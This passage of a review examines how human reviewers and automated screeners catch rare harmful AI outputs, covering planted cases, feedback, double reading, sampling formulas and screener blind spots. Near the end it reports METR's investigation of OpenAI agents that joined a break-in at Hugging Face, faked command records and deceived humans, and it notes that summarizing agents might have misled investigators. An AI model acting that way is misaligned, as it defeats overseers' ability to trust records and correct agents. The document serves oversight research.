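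Showing people less at a time has not solved the problem either. *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence* (Kunar, Rich and Wolfe, 2010) split each display in two, across space or time, and the low-prevalence effect remained. Splitting a page of 20 replies into two pages of ten is therefore unlikely to be enough, although this inference is weak for replies the reviewer would have read one by one anyway.

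Letting people take back an answer helps somewhat. Fleck and Mitroff found that a correction key recovered many misses. In later experiments with harder searches, it reduced the low-prevalence effect but did not eliminate it. An undo button is very easy to add, but it recovers only the targets that a reviewer has noticed.

### Planted cases

Wolfe and colleagues had more success in 2007 when they made targets seem more common. Their participants searched 1,000 luggage X-rays without feedback, and 2% of these contained a weapon. Interspersed with them were ten bursts of 40 other X-rays, half of which contained a weapon, and participants got feedback on those. Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that participants then did not miss a larger share of the rare weapons than of the common ones. Participants also raised more false alarms, so their sensitivity hardly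 changed. The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether scattering the planted cases would work as well as a burst. In the study, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In one condition, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with planted Ts among the 250, and each planted display stayed up afterward for three seconds with the T circled. In another, the students got a single burst of 50 extra displays, half with a T. Both methods gave students 20% more displays to search. Compared with a run that had no extra displays, both improved detection of the real targets by about the same amount, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

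The second experiment tested whether the benefit extends to other targets. The 160 participants looked for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of the real displays. Becker and colleagues varied how many of the 50 planted cases contained each letter. People improved most on a letter that appeared in all the planted cases (an effect of 0.82 standard deviations), slightly on one that appeared in a fifth of them (0.25), and not at all on one that appeared in none.

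Eye tracking in the third experiment helped explain this. With planted cases, 32 people found 76% of the real targets, up from 68%. Their eyes went first to letters resembling the target that appeared most often in the planted cases, and the share of targets they missed without ever looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. They did not look at more letters before answering "absent", and they were no more likely to recognize a target once they had looked at it.

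In the fourth experiment, some of the 81 participants got feedback on the planted cases and the rest did not. Detection of the letter that appeared in most of the planted cases rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, and the improvement did not depend reliably on feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted cases work mainly by making a particular target seem more common. They still recommend feedback, because without it people who miss a planted case don't know it was there.

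An organization that planted only transcripts in which an agent deletes files might therefore make its reviewers better at noticing deletions but no better at noticing an agent that copies a password. Reviewers might even look at commands first and reach other parts of the transcript later. The inference that planted cases won't help with very different kinds of harm is moderately strong, because it fits earlier evidence that people miss a target more often when its kind is rare. But the experiment is an extreme case, since Becker and colleagues chose letters with no features in common.

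Planting cases of one kind of harm may help reviewers catch similar kinds. Chen and Howe recount that people looking for tools in general were better at finding a rare tool when another tool appeared often. A water bottle in 44% of displays did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. Becker and colleagues suggest that planting a varied set of weapons might improve detection of all weapons, but nobody has tested this. For AI review, the safest choice would be to plant many kinds of harm, although each kind would then appear less often.

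The number of planted cases needed is easy to calculate:

planted cases = real outputs × (desired prevalence − real prevalence) ÷ (1 − desired prevalence)

If 10 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, raising the prevalence to 10% requires adding 100 planted harmful cases. Raising it to 25%, the level in Becker and colleagues' first experiment, requires 320. This adds a lot of reading if the outputs are long transcripts.

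Chen and Howe compared planting cases with using the same effort for a second reader. In the first arrangement, two people searched every display and a third settled disagreements. In the second, one person searched each display, and planted cases replaced the second person's work, raising the prevalence from 4% to 44%. They told participants about the planted cases because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists.

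People found more targets with planted cases. But when the targets were fuzzy disks that resembled tumors, false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. Only 14 people did the initial searches in each experiment, so the estimates are rough. Chen and Howe also cite two studies in which bursts of common targets improved the sensitivity of cervical cancer readers and newly trained airport screeners.

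Becker and colleagues probably saw so few false alarms because a T is hard to mistake for an L. A manipulative reply can be hard to distinguish from a persuasive one, so planting cases of manipulation would probably make reviewers flag more harmless replies. Planting clear-cut harms, such as an agent deleting a backup, should cause fewer false alarms.

### Planted threats at airports

Many airports already use planted cases. In *threat image projection*, software inserts a stored image of a threat, such as a gun or bomb, into the X-ray of a real bag. Screeners who detect the threat learn immediately that it was fictional. Under European Union rules, screeners who find too few of these threats must take extra training and pass a test before they resume work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

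Published evidence on whether this improves detection is limited. Becker and colleagues cite work by Catchpole and colleagues in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that did not. Screeners also found their job more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and performance data from the system are classified, so its effect is hard to assess.

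A high score on planted threats may also be a poor measure of how well screeners find real ones. At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners found 88% of the planted threats. The researchers had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images, and estimated that 34% of planted threats looked wrong. Some were in impossible positions, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe. Others were in places where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Among threats projected onto loose items in a tray, 65% looked wrong, compared with 8% of those projected onto bags.

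Planted AI outputs could also look out of place. If a reviewer's queue contains replies from one model, a harmful reply written by a person or another model may stand out by its style. Reviewers could then learn to spot the style and score well without getting better at recognizing harm. This inference is fairly strong because it only requires planted cases to differ visibly from the rest. Real harmful outputs from the same model would look more natural, but the available ones would mostly be those that someone had already caught. A score based on them would probably overstate how much of the remaining harm reviewers find.

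### Choosing the most suspicious item

Another approach is to remove the "absent" answer so that people cannot give it too readily. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* (2022), Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item most similar to the target in every display, whether or not a target was present. In three experiments with 41, 40 and 44 adults, the usual instructions produced a strong low-prevalence effect, while the new instructions produced no detectable one.

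The drawback of making people pick an object from every display is that they also pick one when there is no target. In *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect*, Gillies and Kosovicheva therefore had participants click on the most T-like object and then say whether it was a true T. The low-prevalence effect returned in the second answer, because participants were less willing to call a true T a T when true Ts were rare.

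In batch review, the equivalent instruction would be to pick the most worrying output in each batch and pass it to a second person. Suppose a reviewer with the d′ of 2.6 from the earlier example reads 1,000 outputs, 10 of which are harmful, and always picks the one with the most evidence of harm. If the harmful outputs are spread randomly among the batches, signal detection theory predicts these averages:

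| Outputs in each batch | Outputs picked | Harmful outputs picked, of 10 | Harmless outputs picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 8 | 92 |
| 20 | 50 | 7 | 43 |
| 50 | 20 | 5 | 15 |

A reviewer catches more harmful outputs in smaller batches because each one is compared with fewer others and is less likely to share a batch with another harmful output. The reviewer in the earlier example, who could flag any number of outputs, also caught seven harmful outputs but flagged only 20 harmless ones. Picking from batches of 20 would therefore send 23 more harmless outputs to the second person.

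In return, the first reviewer's reluctance to flag no longer affects how many items they catch. If they could flag freely, a stricter criterion of 1.29 would reduce that number from seven to five, but they would still catch seven by picking one output per batch.

The second person still has to make a yes-or-no decision, but 14% of the picks would be harmful, compared with 1% of the original outputs. That should weaken the low-prevalence effect but not remove it, since people also miss more targets at 10% prevalence than at 50%.

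The case for trying this is moderately strong for short replies but weak for transcripts, because few people could keep 20 long ones in mind well enough to compare them. The method also suits only rare harm. If a fifth of the outputs were harmful, a batch of 20 would contain four on average, and the reviewer could pick only one.

### Feedback and motivation

Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, tested whether telling people they were doing badly would make them miss fewer cancers. Sixty people without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 4% of which had an image of a tumor added. After each block, one group read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they themselves were missing about 40%. A second group read that they were missing about 16.5%, and a third got no feedback. Everyone in a group saw the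 same numbers, whatever their actual results.

People who got the bad news missed fewer cancers and took longer before answering "absent". They also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity did not reliably change, which suggests they had become more willing to say "cancer". The good news had no detectable effect. In a second experiment, Kunar and colleagues also falsely told people that they were raising too many false alarms. This removed the benefit, because those people did not miss reliably fewer cancers than a control group, and they still raised more false alarms.

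An organization that gave its reviewers false feedback would be lying to them about their work, which is hard to justify when honest methods are available. Careful and careless reviewers would also get the same feedback, so it could not identify who needed help. If the reviewers found out, they might ignore accurate feedback later. Kunar and colleagues did not measure whether participants believed the figures.

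An honest alternative to false feedback is to tell reviewers how many planted cases they missed. The planting doesn't seem to need to be secret, because Chen and Howe's participants found more targets even though they knew about it. But accurate scores may not have the same effect as false ones. In Kunar and colleagues' first experiment, only negative feedback changed people's behavior, so a good score might not change how a reviewer works.

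Appeals to motivation had mixed results in the same series of experiments, each with 20 people per group. People who signed a pledge to search as well as they could missed fewer Ts among Ls, but the pledge made no detectable difference with mammograms. In the last experiment, one group read a neutral text about breast screening, and the other read a more emotional one about the harm of wrong diagnoses and how careful searching might help to save lives. The second group missed fewer cancers, with no detectable rise in false alarms.

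Money can also reduce the low-prevalence effect. Kunar and colleagues describe a study that did this by rewarding correct answers and penalizing misses. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent did it by attaching high rewards to the rarest of several targets.

Telling reviewers how a missed AI output could harm a user is honest and nearly free. The evidence that it would reduce misses is weak, because the participants in the trials were volunteers with little at stake, while professional reviewers may already care about the result. Paying reviewers a bonus for each harmful output they find might also lead them to flag doubtful ones.

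### A second reader

A second person can catch what the first misses, but only if they don't both miss the same things. Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips, in *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search* (2021), gave people 1,000 mammograms, 2% of which had an added tumor. In one experiment, 12 pairs worked in separate rooms, and the researchers counted a tumor as found if either person reported it. After people had corrected their slips, the pairs missed no tumors. Another 12 pairs sat together and agreed on each answer, and showed no reliable low-prevalence effect.

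Pairs had better sensitivity when they sat together. When they worked apart, their combined answer mainly became more likely to be "present", since one person's report was enough. These participants were all looking for copies of the same tumor, which the researchers had made clearly visible to anyone who looked at it. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found only a small benefit from a second searcher when people looked for weapons in luggage. If one person missed a weapon, the other tended to miss it too.

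*Errors in visual search* may help reconcile these results. When targets were clearly visible, people missed them almost at random, so a second look had a good chance of finding the ones they had missed. When targets were harder to see, people were more likely to miss the same ones repeatedly.

Adding a second, equally good reviewer to the one who catches 7 of 10 harmful outputs would reduce the misses from three to about one if the two made mistakes independently. Their false alarms would rise from 20 to about 40 if a flag from either was enough. But if nobody with their training could recognize two of the ten harmful outputs, the pair would still miss about two. In either case, the second reviewer would have to read all 1,000 outputs.

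Clinical results suggest that adding a second reader helps only a little. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* covers 28,636 women. Two readers found 148 cancers, compared with 137 for one reader, or one more cancer for every 2,600 extra readings. The second reader also raised the share of women recalled from 4.6% to 4.8%.

In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, adding a second radiologist raised the share of cancers found from 63.9% to 68.6%. The pairs found 37 more cancers than the first readers alone and referred 148 more women. Two of the eight radiologists were breast specialists, and they found 25 of the 37 cancers that the first reader had missed. Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips note that other clinical studies have found no reliable gain from a second reader.

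A second reviewer with different expertise may therefore help more than a second reviewer like the first. This inference is moderately strong for AI outputs that require specialist knowledge. In the test with teaching videos, all 12 experts accepted the same mistake about cell division, so a second reviewer from that group would not have caught it.

### Trials with AI output

No known trial has tested whether any of these remedies helps people find rare harm in AI output. In several studies, researchers planted errors in AI work to measure how often people missed them, not to train people to notice other errors.

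The study of silent defects in an agent's code comes closest to testing feedback. The programmers did better after seeing their first results, but the study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice could explain the improvement.

No study has properly tested warnings either. The programmers and the experts who checked an AI judge's scores had all received some warning. There was no unwarned group to compare them with, so it is unclear whether the warnings helped them catch more errors.

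Nobody seems to have tested AI reviewers with forced delays, marking the unread parts of transcripts, picking the worst output in each batch, or false feedback. There is also no controlled comparison of one human reader with two.

A trial of planted cases would be fairly easy to run. An organization could randomly assign reviewers to queues with or without planted cases, then give both groups the same new queue and count how many known harmful outputs each group finds. To test whether the benefit extends to kinds of harm that the planted cases didn't cover, the new queue would need to include some.

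## Calculations of how many outputs to read and what automated screening adds

The remedies in those trials can help only with outputs that a person reads. When a batch is too large to read in full, which outputs the reviewer reads can matter more than the reviewer's skill. For example, suppose a batch of 20,000 outputs contains 10 harmful ones, and the reviewer catches 70% of the harmful outputs they read.

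If the reviewer reads 400 outputs chosen at random, those will contain 0.2 harmful ones on average, and the reviewer will find 0.14. Reading more helps only in proportion:

| Outputs read at random | Harmful outputs found, on average | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.14 | 13% |
| 2,000 | 0.7 | 52% |
| 7,400 | 2.6 | 95% |
| 20,000 | 7 | Almost 100% |

The 70% catch rate is an assumption. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that it is unclear how often errors introduced by AI escape human review, and suggest that companies study in retrospect how effective their oversight was. The experiments on rare targets suggest that a reviewer who catches 70% of fairly common problems would catch a smaller share of problems that appear in one in 2,000 outputs.

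### What a screener adds

Suppose an automated screener first checks the whole batch, flagging 80% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flagging 2% of the harmless ones. It passes on 8 harmful outputs and about 400 harmless ones. The reviewer reads all 408 and finds about 5.6 of the harmful ones (8 × 0.7), which is 40 times as many as with random reading, for almost the same effort. A reviewer reading at random would have to read 16,000 outputs to find that many.

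Screening helps by raising the prevalence of harmful outputs in the reviewer's pile from 0.05% to 2%, and the size of that increase depends mostly on the screener's false alarm rate. If the screener wrongly flagged 10% of harmless outputs, it would pass on about 2,007 outputs, and a reviewer with time to read only 400 would find about 1.1 harmful ones. Halving the screener's hit rate to 40% instead would matter less, because the reviewer would still find 2.8.

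Even in the original example, 4.4 of the 10 harmful outputs go undetected. The reviewer reads 2.4 of them without recognizing the harm, and the screener does not send the other two to the reviewer.

### Shared blind spots

The figure of 5.6 holds only if the screener and the reviewer miss things independently. They might not, especially if the screener learned from reviewers' past decisions.

Suppose an organization measured the 80% and 70% rates with planted cases of familiar kinds, but three of the ten harmful outputs are of a kind that neither the screener nor the reviewer recognizes. The rates then apply only to the other seven, and the reviewer finds 7 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 3.9. These are all familiar kinds, so the reviewer could not tell from the results that the three unfamiliar outputs exist.

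Overlapping misses have a different effect if the 80% and 70% are correct for all ten harmful outputs. In the extreme case, the seven that the reviewer can recognize are all among the eight that the screener flags, so the reviewer finds all seven instead of 5.6. But the reviewer can't recognize the two harmful outputs in the unflagged pile, so would find nothing by checking it.

| Assumption | Harmful outputs found among those flagged | Harmful outputs left unflagged | Unflagged ones the reviewer would recognize if they read the whole pile |
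|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 5.6 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Three outputs that neither recognizes | 3.9 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Complete overlap, with overall rates unchanged | 7 | 2 | 0 |

A reviewer who reads only flagged outputs can find the screener's false alarms but not its misses. Random checks of the unflagged outputs can reveal misses, but they are much more likely to expose a large failure than a small one. If the reviewer reads 400 of the 19,592 unflagged outputs, the chance of finding either of the two harmful ones is about 3%. If the screener had missed 200 harmful outputs of a kind the reviewer usually recognizes, the chance of finding at least one would be about 94%. These checks work best if the reviewer has different knowledge from whoever trained or tested the screener.

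### How many clean outputs support a claim of safety

An organization may want to claim that harm is rarer than some limit, such as one in 2,000. Suppose a reviewer with perfect judgment reads n random outputs from a continuing stream and finds nothing harmful. If the true prevalence were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim at 95% confidence that prevalence is below p, the organization needs a sample so large that a prevalence of p would produce a clean result at most 5% of the time:

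(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For one in 2,000, p is 0.0005, and n is 2.996 ÷ 0.00050013, or about 5,990 clean outputs.

A reviewer can also get a clean result by missing harmful outputs. If the reviewer catches a share r of them, the chance that a random output is harmful and gets caught is r × p. With r at 0.7, that chance is 0.00035, and the required sample rises to about 8,560 outputs. The required sample is roughly 3 ÷ (r × p).

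The claim depends on an accurate estimate of r, the share of harmful outputs the reviewer catches. If the reviewer actually caught half of them, 8,560 clean outputs would support a limit of only about one in 1,400. A closed batch of 20,000 requires reading somewhat fewer outputs, because each one read leaves fewer unread. Ruling out 10 or more harmful outputs in the batch takes about 5,180 clean outputs with a perfect reviewer and about 7,400 with a reviewer who catches 70% of harmful outputs.

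A model can also fail this test while meeting the limit. If one output in 4,000 were harmful, which is half the permitted rate, the sample would contain no harmful outputs only 22% of the time. At one in 20,000, it would contain none 74% of the time.

By the same formula, a small check of the unflagged pile establishes little. If the 70% reviewer reads 400 unflagged outputs and finds nothing harmful, the organization can conclude with 95% confidence only that prevalence there is below about 1.1%, so the pile could still contain about 210 harmful outputs.

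### Correcting for false alarms

Counting a screener's flags is a poor way to estimate how common harm is. In the example, the screener flags 2.04% of the batch, about 41 times the true prevalence.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, deal with this problem at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. Every day they draw a sample of content that users saw, and a language model labels each item as violating a policy or not. They want to know what share of all views went to violating content. If p is the true share, r the model's hit rate and f its false-alarm rate, then:

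measured share = r × p + f × (1 − p)

When violations are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct detections. If 0.1% of content violates the policy and the model wrongly labels 0.1% of the rest, about half of the violations it reports are false. A poor hit rate does much less harm, because the model can only miss violations that exist, and those are few. Dobi and colleagues therefore write their instructions to the model mainly to reduce false alarms.

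Rearranging the equation gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*:

p = (measured share − f) ÷ (r − f)

In the 20,000-output example, this is (0.02039 − 0.02) ÷ (0.8 − 0.02), or 0.0005, which is correct. But the estimate is correct only because the example gives the exact false-alarm rate, f. If the organization believed f was 1.9% instead of 2%, it would estimate 36 harmful outputs instead of 10. If it believed f was 2.1%, it would estimate −16.

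Estimating f precisely requires people to check many harmless outputs. For a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, they would need to check about 19,600, nearly the whole batch. Dobi and colleagues therefore devote most of their checking to items without violations. They select these items with the same sampling method as the main estimate, since a model may make more errors on risky or popular content. They leave the figure uncorrected in routine reports, but apply the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. When the measured share suddenly rises, they have the model relabel the same items and ask specialists to judge the ones that affect the estimate most.

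For harm as rare as one in 2,000, it is more practical to have a reviewer read every flagged output. The reviewer's false alarms still matter. If the reviewer wrongly confirmed 1% of the 400 harmless outputs, the resulting list would contain four harmless outputs and about 5.6 harmful ones. A second person could check a list that short quickly.

### Weighted sampling

Random reading gives a fair estimate but finds few harmful outputs, while reading only what a screener flags finds more but leaves the rest of the batch unexamined. Weighted sampling is a compromise. Every output has some chance of selection, and riskier ones have a higher chance. Dobi and colleagues use a weight of roughly this form:

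weight = views × (risk scoreᵏ + a small constant)

The exponent k sets how strongly the sample favors high scores. The constant ensures that content with a very low score can still be selected. To correct for the bias toward high scores, each sampled item is weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so an item with a tenth of the usual chance counts ten times as much. The risk score affects only which items are sampled and is never used as a label.

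In three policy areas at Pinterest, adding the risk score raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4. In a simulation with 0.5% violating items, raising k from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. At k = 4, about 20% of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at k = 1, because the sample included so few low-scoring items that each one had a very large effect on the estimate. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk scores much less accurate, the estimates stayed correct on average, but the interval became 63% wider.

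A simple version for the 20,000 outputs would be to read 200 of the 408 flagged ones and 200 of the 19,592 unflagged ones. Each flagged output read then represents about two outputs, and each unflagged one about 98. After an adjustment for the reviewer's 70% catch rate, the estimate would average 10 harmful outputs, which is the correct number. But in almost every sample, the reviewer would find nothing harmful among the unflagged outputs, and those estimates would average about 8. In about one sample in 70, the reviewer would find one harmful unflagged output, which would add 140 to the estimate. The organization should treat such a find as a reason to read more unflagged outputs before accepting the new total.

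### How long to spend on each output

So far the reviewer has caught 70% of harmful outputs regardless of effort. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search that takes time. If an output contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

chance of finding it = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here κ (kappa) is the average time a reviewer takes to find an error when there is one. If κ is 5 minutes, a reviewer who spends 5 minutes per output finds 63% of errors. Spending about 6 minutes raises that to 70%, and 10 minutes raises it to 86%.

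Lijo then asks when checking is worth the time. Let q be the share of outputs with an error, R the minutes it takes to repair an error, and c the minutes it costs later if nobody catches it. At the start of a check, the reviewer finds errors at a rate of q ÷ κ per minute, and each find saves c − R minutes. Checking therefore pays only if q is above this break-even rate:

break-even error rate = κ ÷ (c − R)

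If κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, the break-even rate is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. Above it, the best checking time is κ × ln(q ÷ break-even rate):

| Outputs with an error | Best checking time per output | Outputs with an error that still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

In this model, a better AI system saves the reviewer time, but the share of errors that get through doesn't fall until the system is good enough to leave unchecked. Reducing κ, for example by making outputs easier to verify, lowers that share.

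In the 20,000-output batch, only 0.05% of outputs are harmful, far below the break-even rate. Reading random outputs is worthwhile only if missing a harmful one is as bad as losing more than about 10,010 minutes of work, or a month of full-time work. A leaked password or dangerous medical advice could easily do that much damage. In the flagged pile, where 2% of outputs are harmful, reading is worthwhile even if a miss is only as bad as losing 600 minutes. The optimal reading time under the model is then about 4.2 minutes per output, enough to catch 57% of the harmful ones.

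These results depend on several assumptions, some of which are doubtful for batch review:

| Assumption in the model | How it could fail in batch review |
|---|---|
| An output has at most one error that matters | An agent's run can contain several |
| The chance of finding a remaining error is the same in every minute | Attention may drift, and someone without the right knowledge may never find the error |
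| A repaired output is sound | The repair may leave or introduce a fault |
| The reviewer minimizes total time, including the later cost of missed errors | Someone else often bears that cost |
| The reviewer sets a checking time in advance and uses all of it | People may stop at the first problem |
| The reviewer raises no false alarms | Human reviewers do raise them |

Lijo shows that the constant 0.85% depends on the assumed shape of the search curve. Whatever the shape, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate is predicted to spend no more time checking than a well-informed reviewer and to let through at least as many errors.

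### A test on an AI reviewer

Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked short briefs that each contained nine financial figures, and some briefs had one planted error. The reviewer could look up the correct figures one at a time. According to its instructions, each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error wasted 10 hours, so checking all nine figures saved time on average only if more than 4.5% of briefs had an error.

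When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as errors became more common. The model predicts a gradual increase, but 96% of the reviews included either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, three-quarters of the reviews included no lookups, and at 10% and above, every review included all nine.

In another test, 30% of the briefs had an error, but Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. When Lijo gave the true rate, no wrong figures got through. Telling the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

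The reviewer corrected every error that was exposed by a line it looked up, so all of its misses came from looking up too few lines. People, by contrast, often miss targets they have looked at. Lijo's experiment is therefore moderately strong evidence that an automated screener shouldn't be told that a model is reliable, but only weak evidence about human reviewers. The experiment also tested only one AI reviewer, whose instructions spelled out the costs, and included almost no errors at the lowest error rates.

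### Errors that automated screeners overlook

A language model that reads every output in full can still overlook some kinds of harm. Fox and colleagues measured how much worse models are at noticing omissions than other errors. They built 500 pairs of medical notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one error. In 298 pairs the copy lacked a fact, and in 202 it had added or altered content. A language model judged the notes against a transcript of the consultation, using eight designs.

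The designs ranked the sound note above the faulty one in 79–94% of pairs with added or altered content, but in only 50–63% of pairs with omissions. Guessing would give 50%. Asking explicitly about omissions, collecting eight answers instead of one, and having software rewrite the instructions did not make any design usable on single notes. Fox and colleagues attribute this to omissions leaving no text for the model to point to.

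Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. The table applies the resulting rates to the 20,000-output batch, on the assumption that all 10 harmful outputs are omissions and the reviewer reads everything flagged:

| Screener | Omissions flagged | Sound notes flagged | Outputs the reviewer must read | Harmful outputs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
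| Best of the eight designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 1,300 | 0.6 |
| Lists and checks facts in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 542 | 1.7 |
| Lists and checks facts in one step | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1,243 | 2.6 |

Even the most successful screener in the table gives the reviewer fewer than half of the 5.6 harmful outputs in the original example, and about three times as much to read. Both improved methods also failed when the note repeated the missing fact elsewhere.

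These exact rates are unlikely to apply to other material. The cut-offs that Fox and colleagues chose did not carry over even to real notes from commercial products. They also ran the eight designs without extended reasoning, and one set of instructions worked much better when the model was allowed to reason. But the finding gives moderately strong support for checking specific requirements, such as "Does the reply mention other medicines that contain paracetamol?", instead of asking whether anything is missing. It is also a reason to have people check unflagged outputs, since the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study did not have the same trouble with omissions.

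Sorting outputs by a model's overall score can fail too. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), two older open-weight models reviewed 165 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. When they reviewed the papers without the figures, their average scores for clear rejections, borderline papers and clear acceptances were all between 7.0 and 7.2 out of 10. Human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8.

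Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers. The models found 12.1% of them, and 22.2% when told to cross-check the text against the results and figures. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described figures anyway. Newer models would probably find more errors, so these rates are weak evidence about current screeners. An organization can test its own screener by planting errors in outputs and checking whether those outputs score worse.

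### How METR read the records of 1,200 agents

METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of their developers, combined screening, random samples and human reading in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigation covered about 1,200 OpenAI agents, many of which took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged only a million tokens, one person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them.

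The investigators screened the full set 12 times with a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, each time looking for one kind of behavior, such as deceiving humans or tampering with transcripts. For each stretch of text, the model listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An AI agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the other listed entries, searched some of the transcripts further, and wrote up the results. The investigators read selected passages, most of them flagged by the AI agents, and some chosen at random.

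The screener missed cases that the investigators knew about. One sweep found 96 transcripts in which agents had successfully faked the record of a command, but it overlooked faking by one of the most prominent agents. An earlier sweep for deception had missed this behavior entirely. In their reports, the AI agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one report described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The reports ran to well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to read some of the results. METR could not rule out that the AI agents had deliberately misled the investigators.

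METR used random sampling to check whether its set of transcripts included the relevant ones. OpenAI had at first supplied about 285, mostly chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. The agents had left tens of thousands of messages on a shared board, so the investigators drew 100 at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen concerned the break-in, and the investigators could trace only three of those. A more thorough search by OpenAI traced six, and a larger sample indicated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

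OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts that it had found with a simple search for use of the board, some of which were also in the first set. This time, the investigators traced 99 of 100 random messages to agents in the new set, although a few of the matches were only probable. If all the matches were right, the investigators could conclude at 95% confidence that agents outside the set had written less than about 4.7% of the messages.

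This check worked because the messages came from a record that did not depend on how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts. It could not show what the 12 sweeps had missed inside those transcripts. To estimate that, people who could recognize what the screener had overlooked would need to read a random sample of the passages it had not listed.
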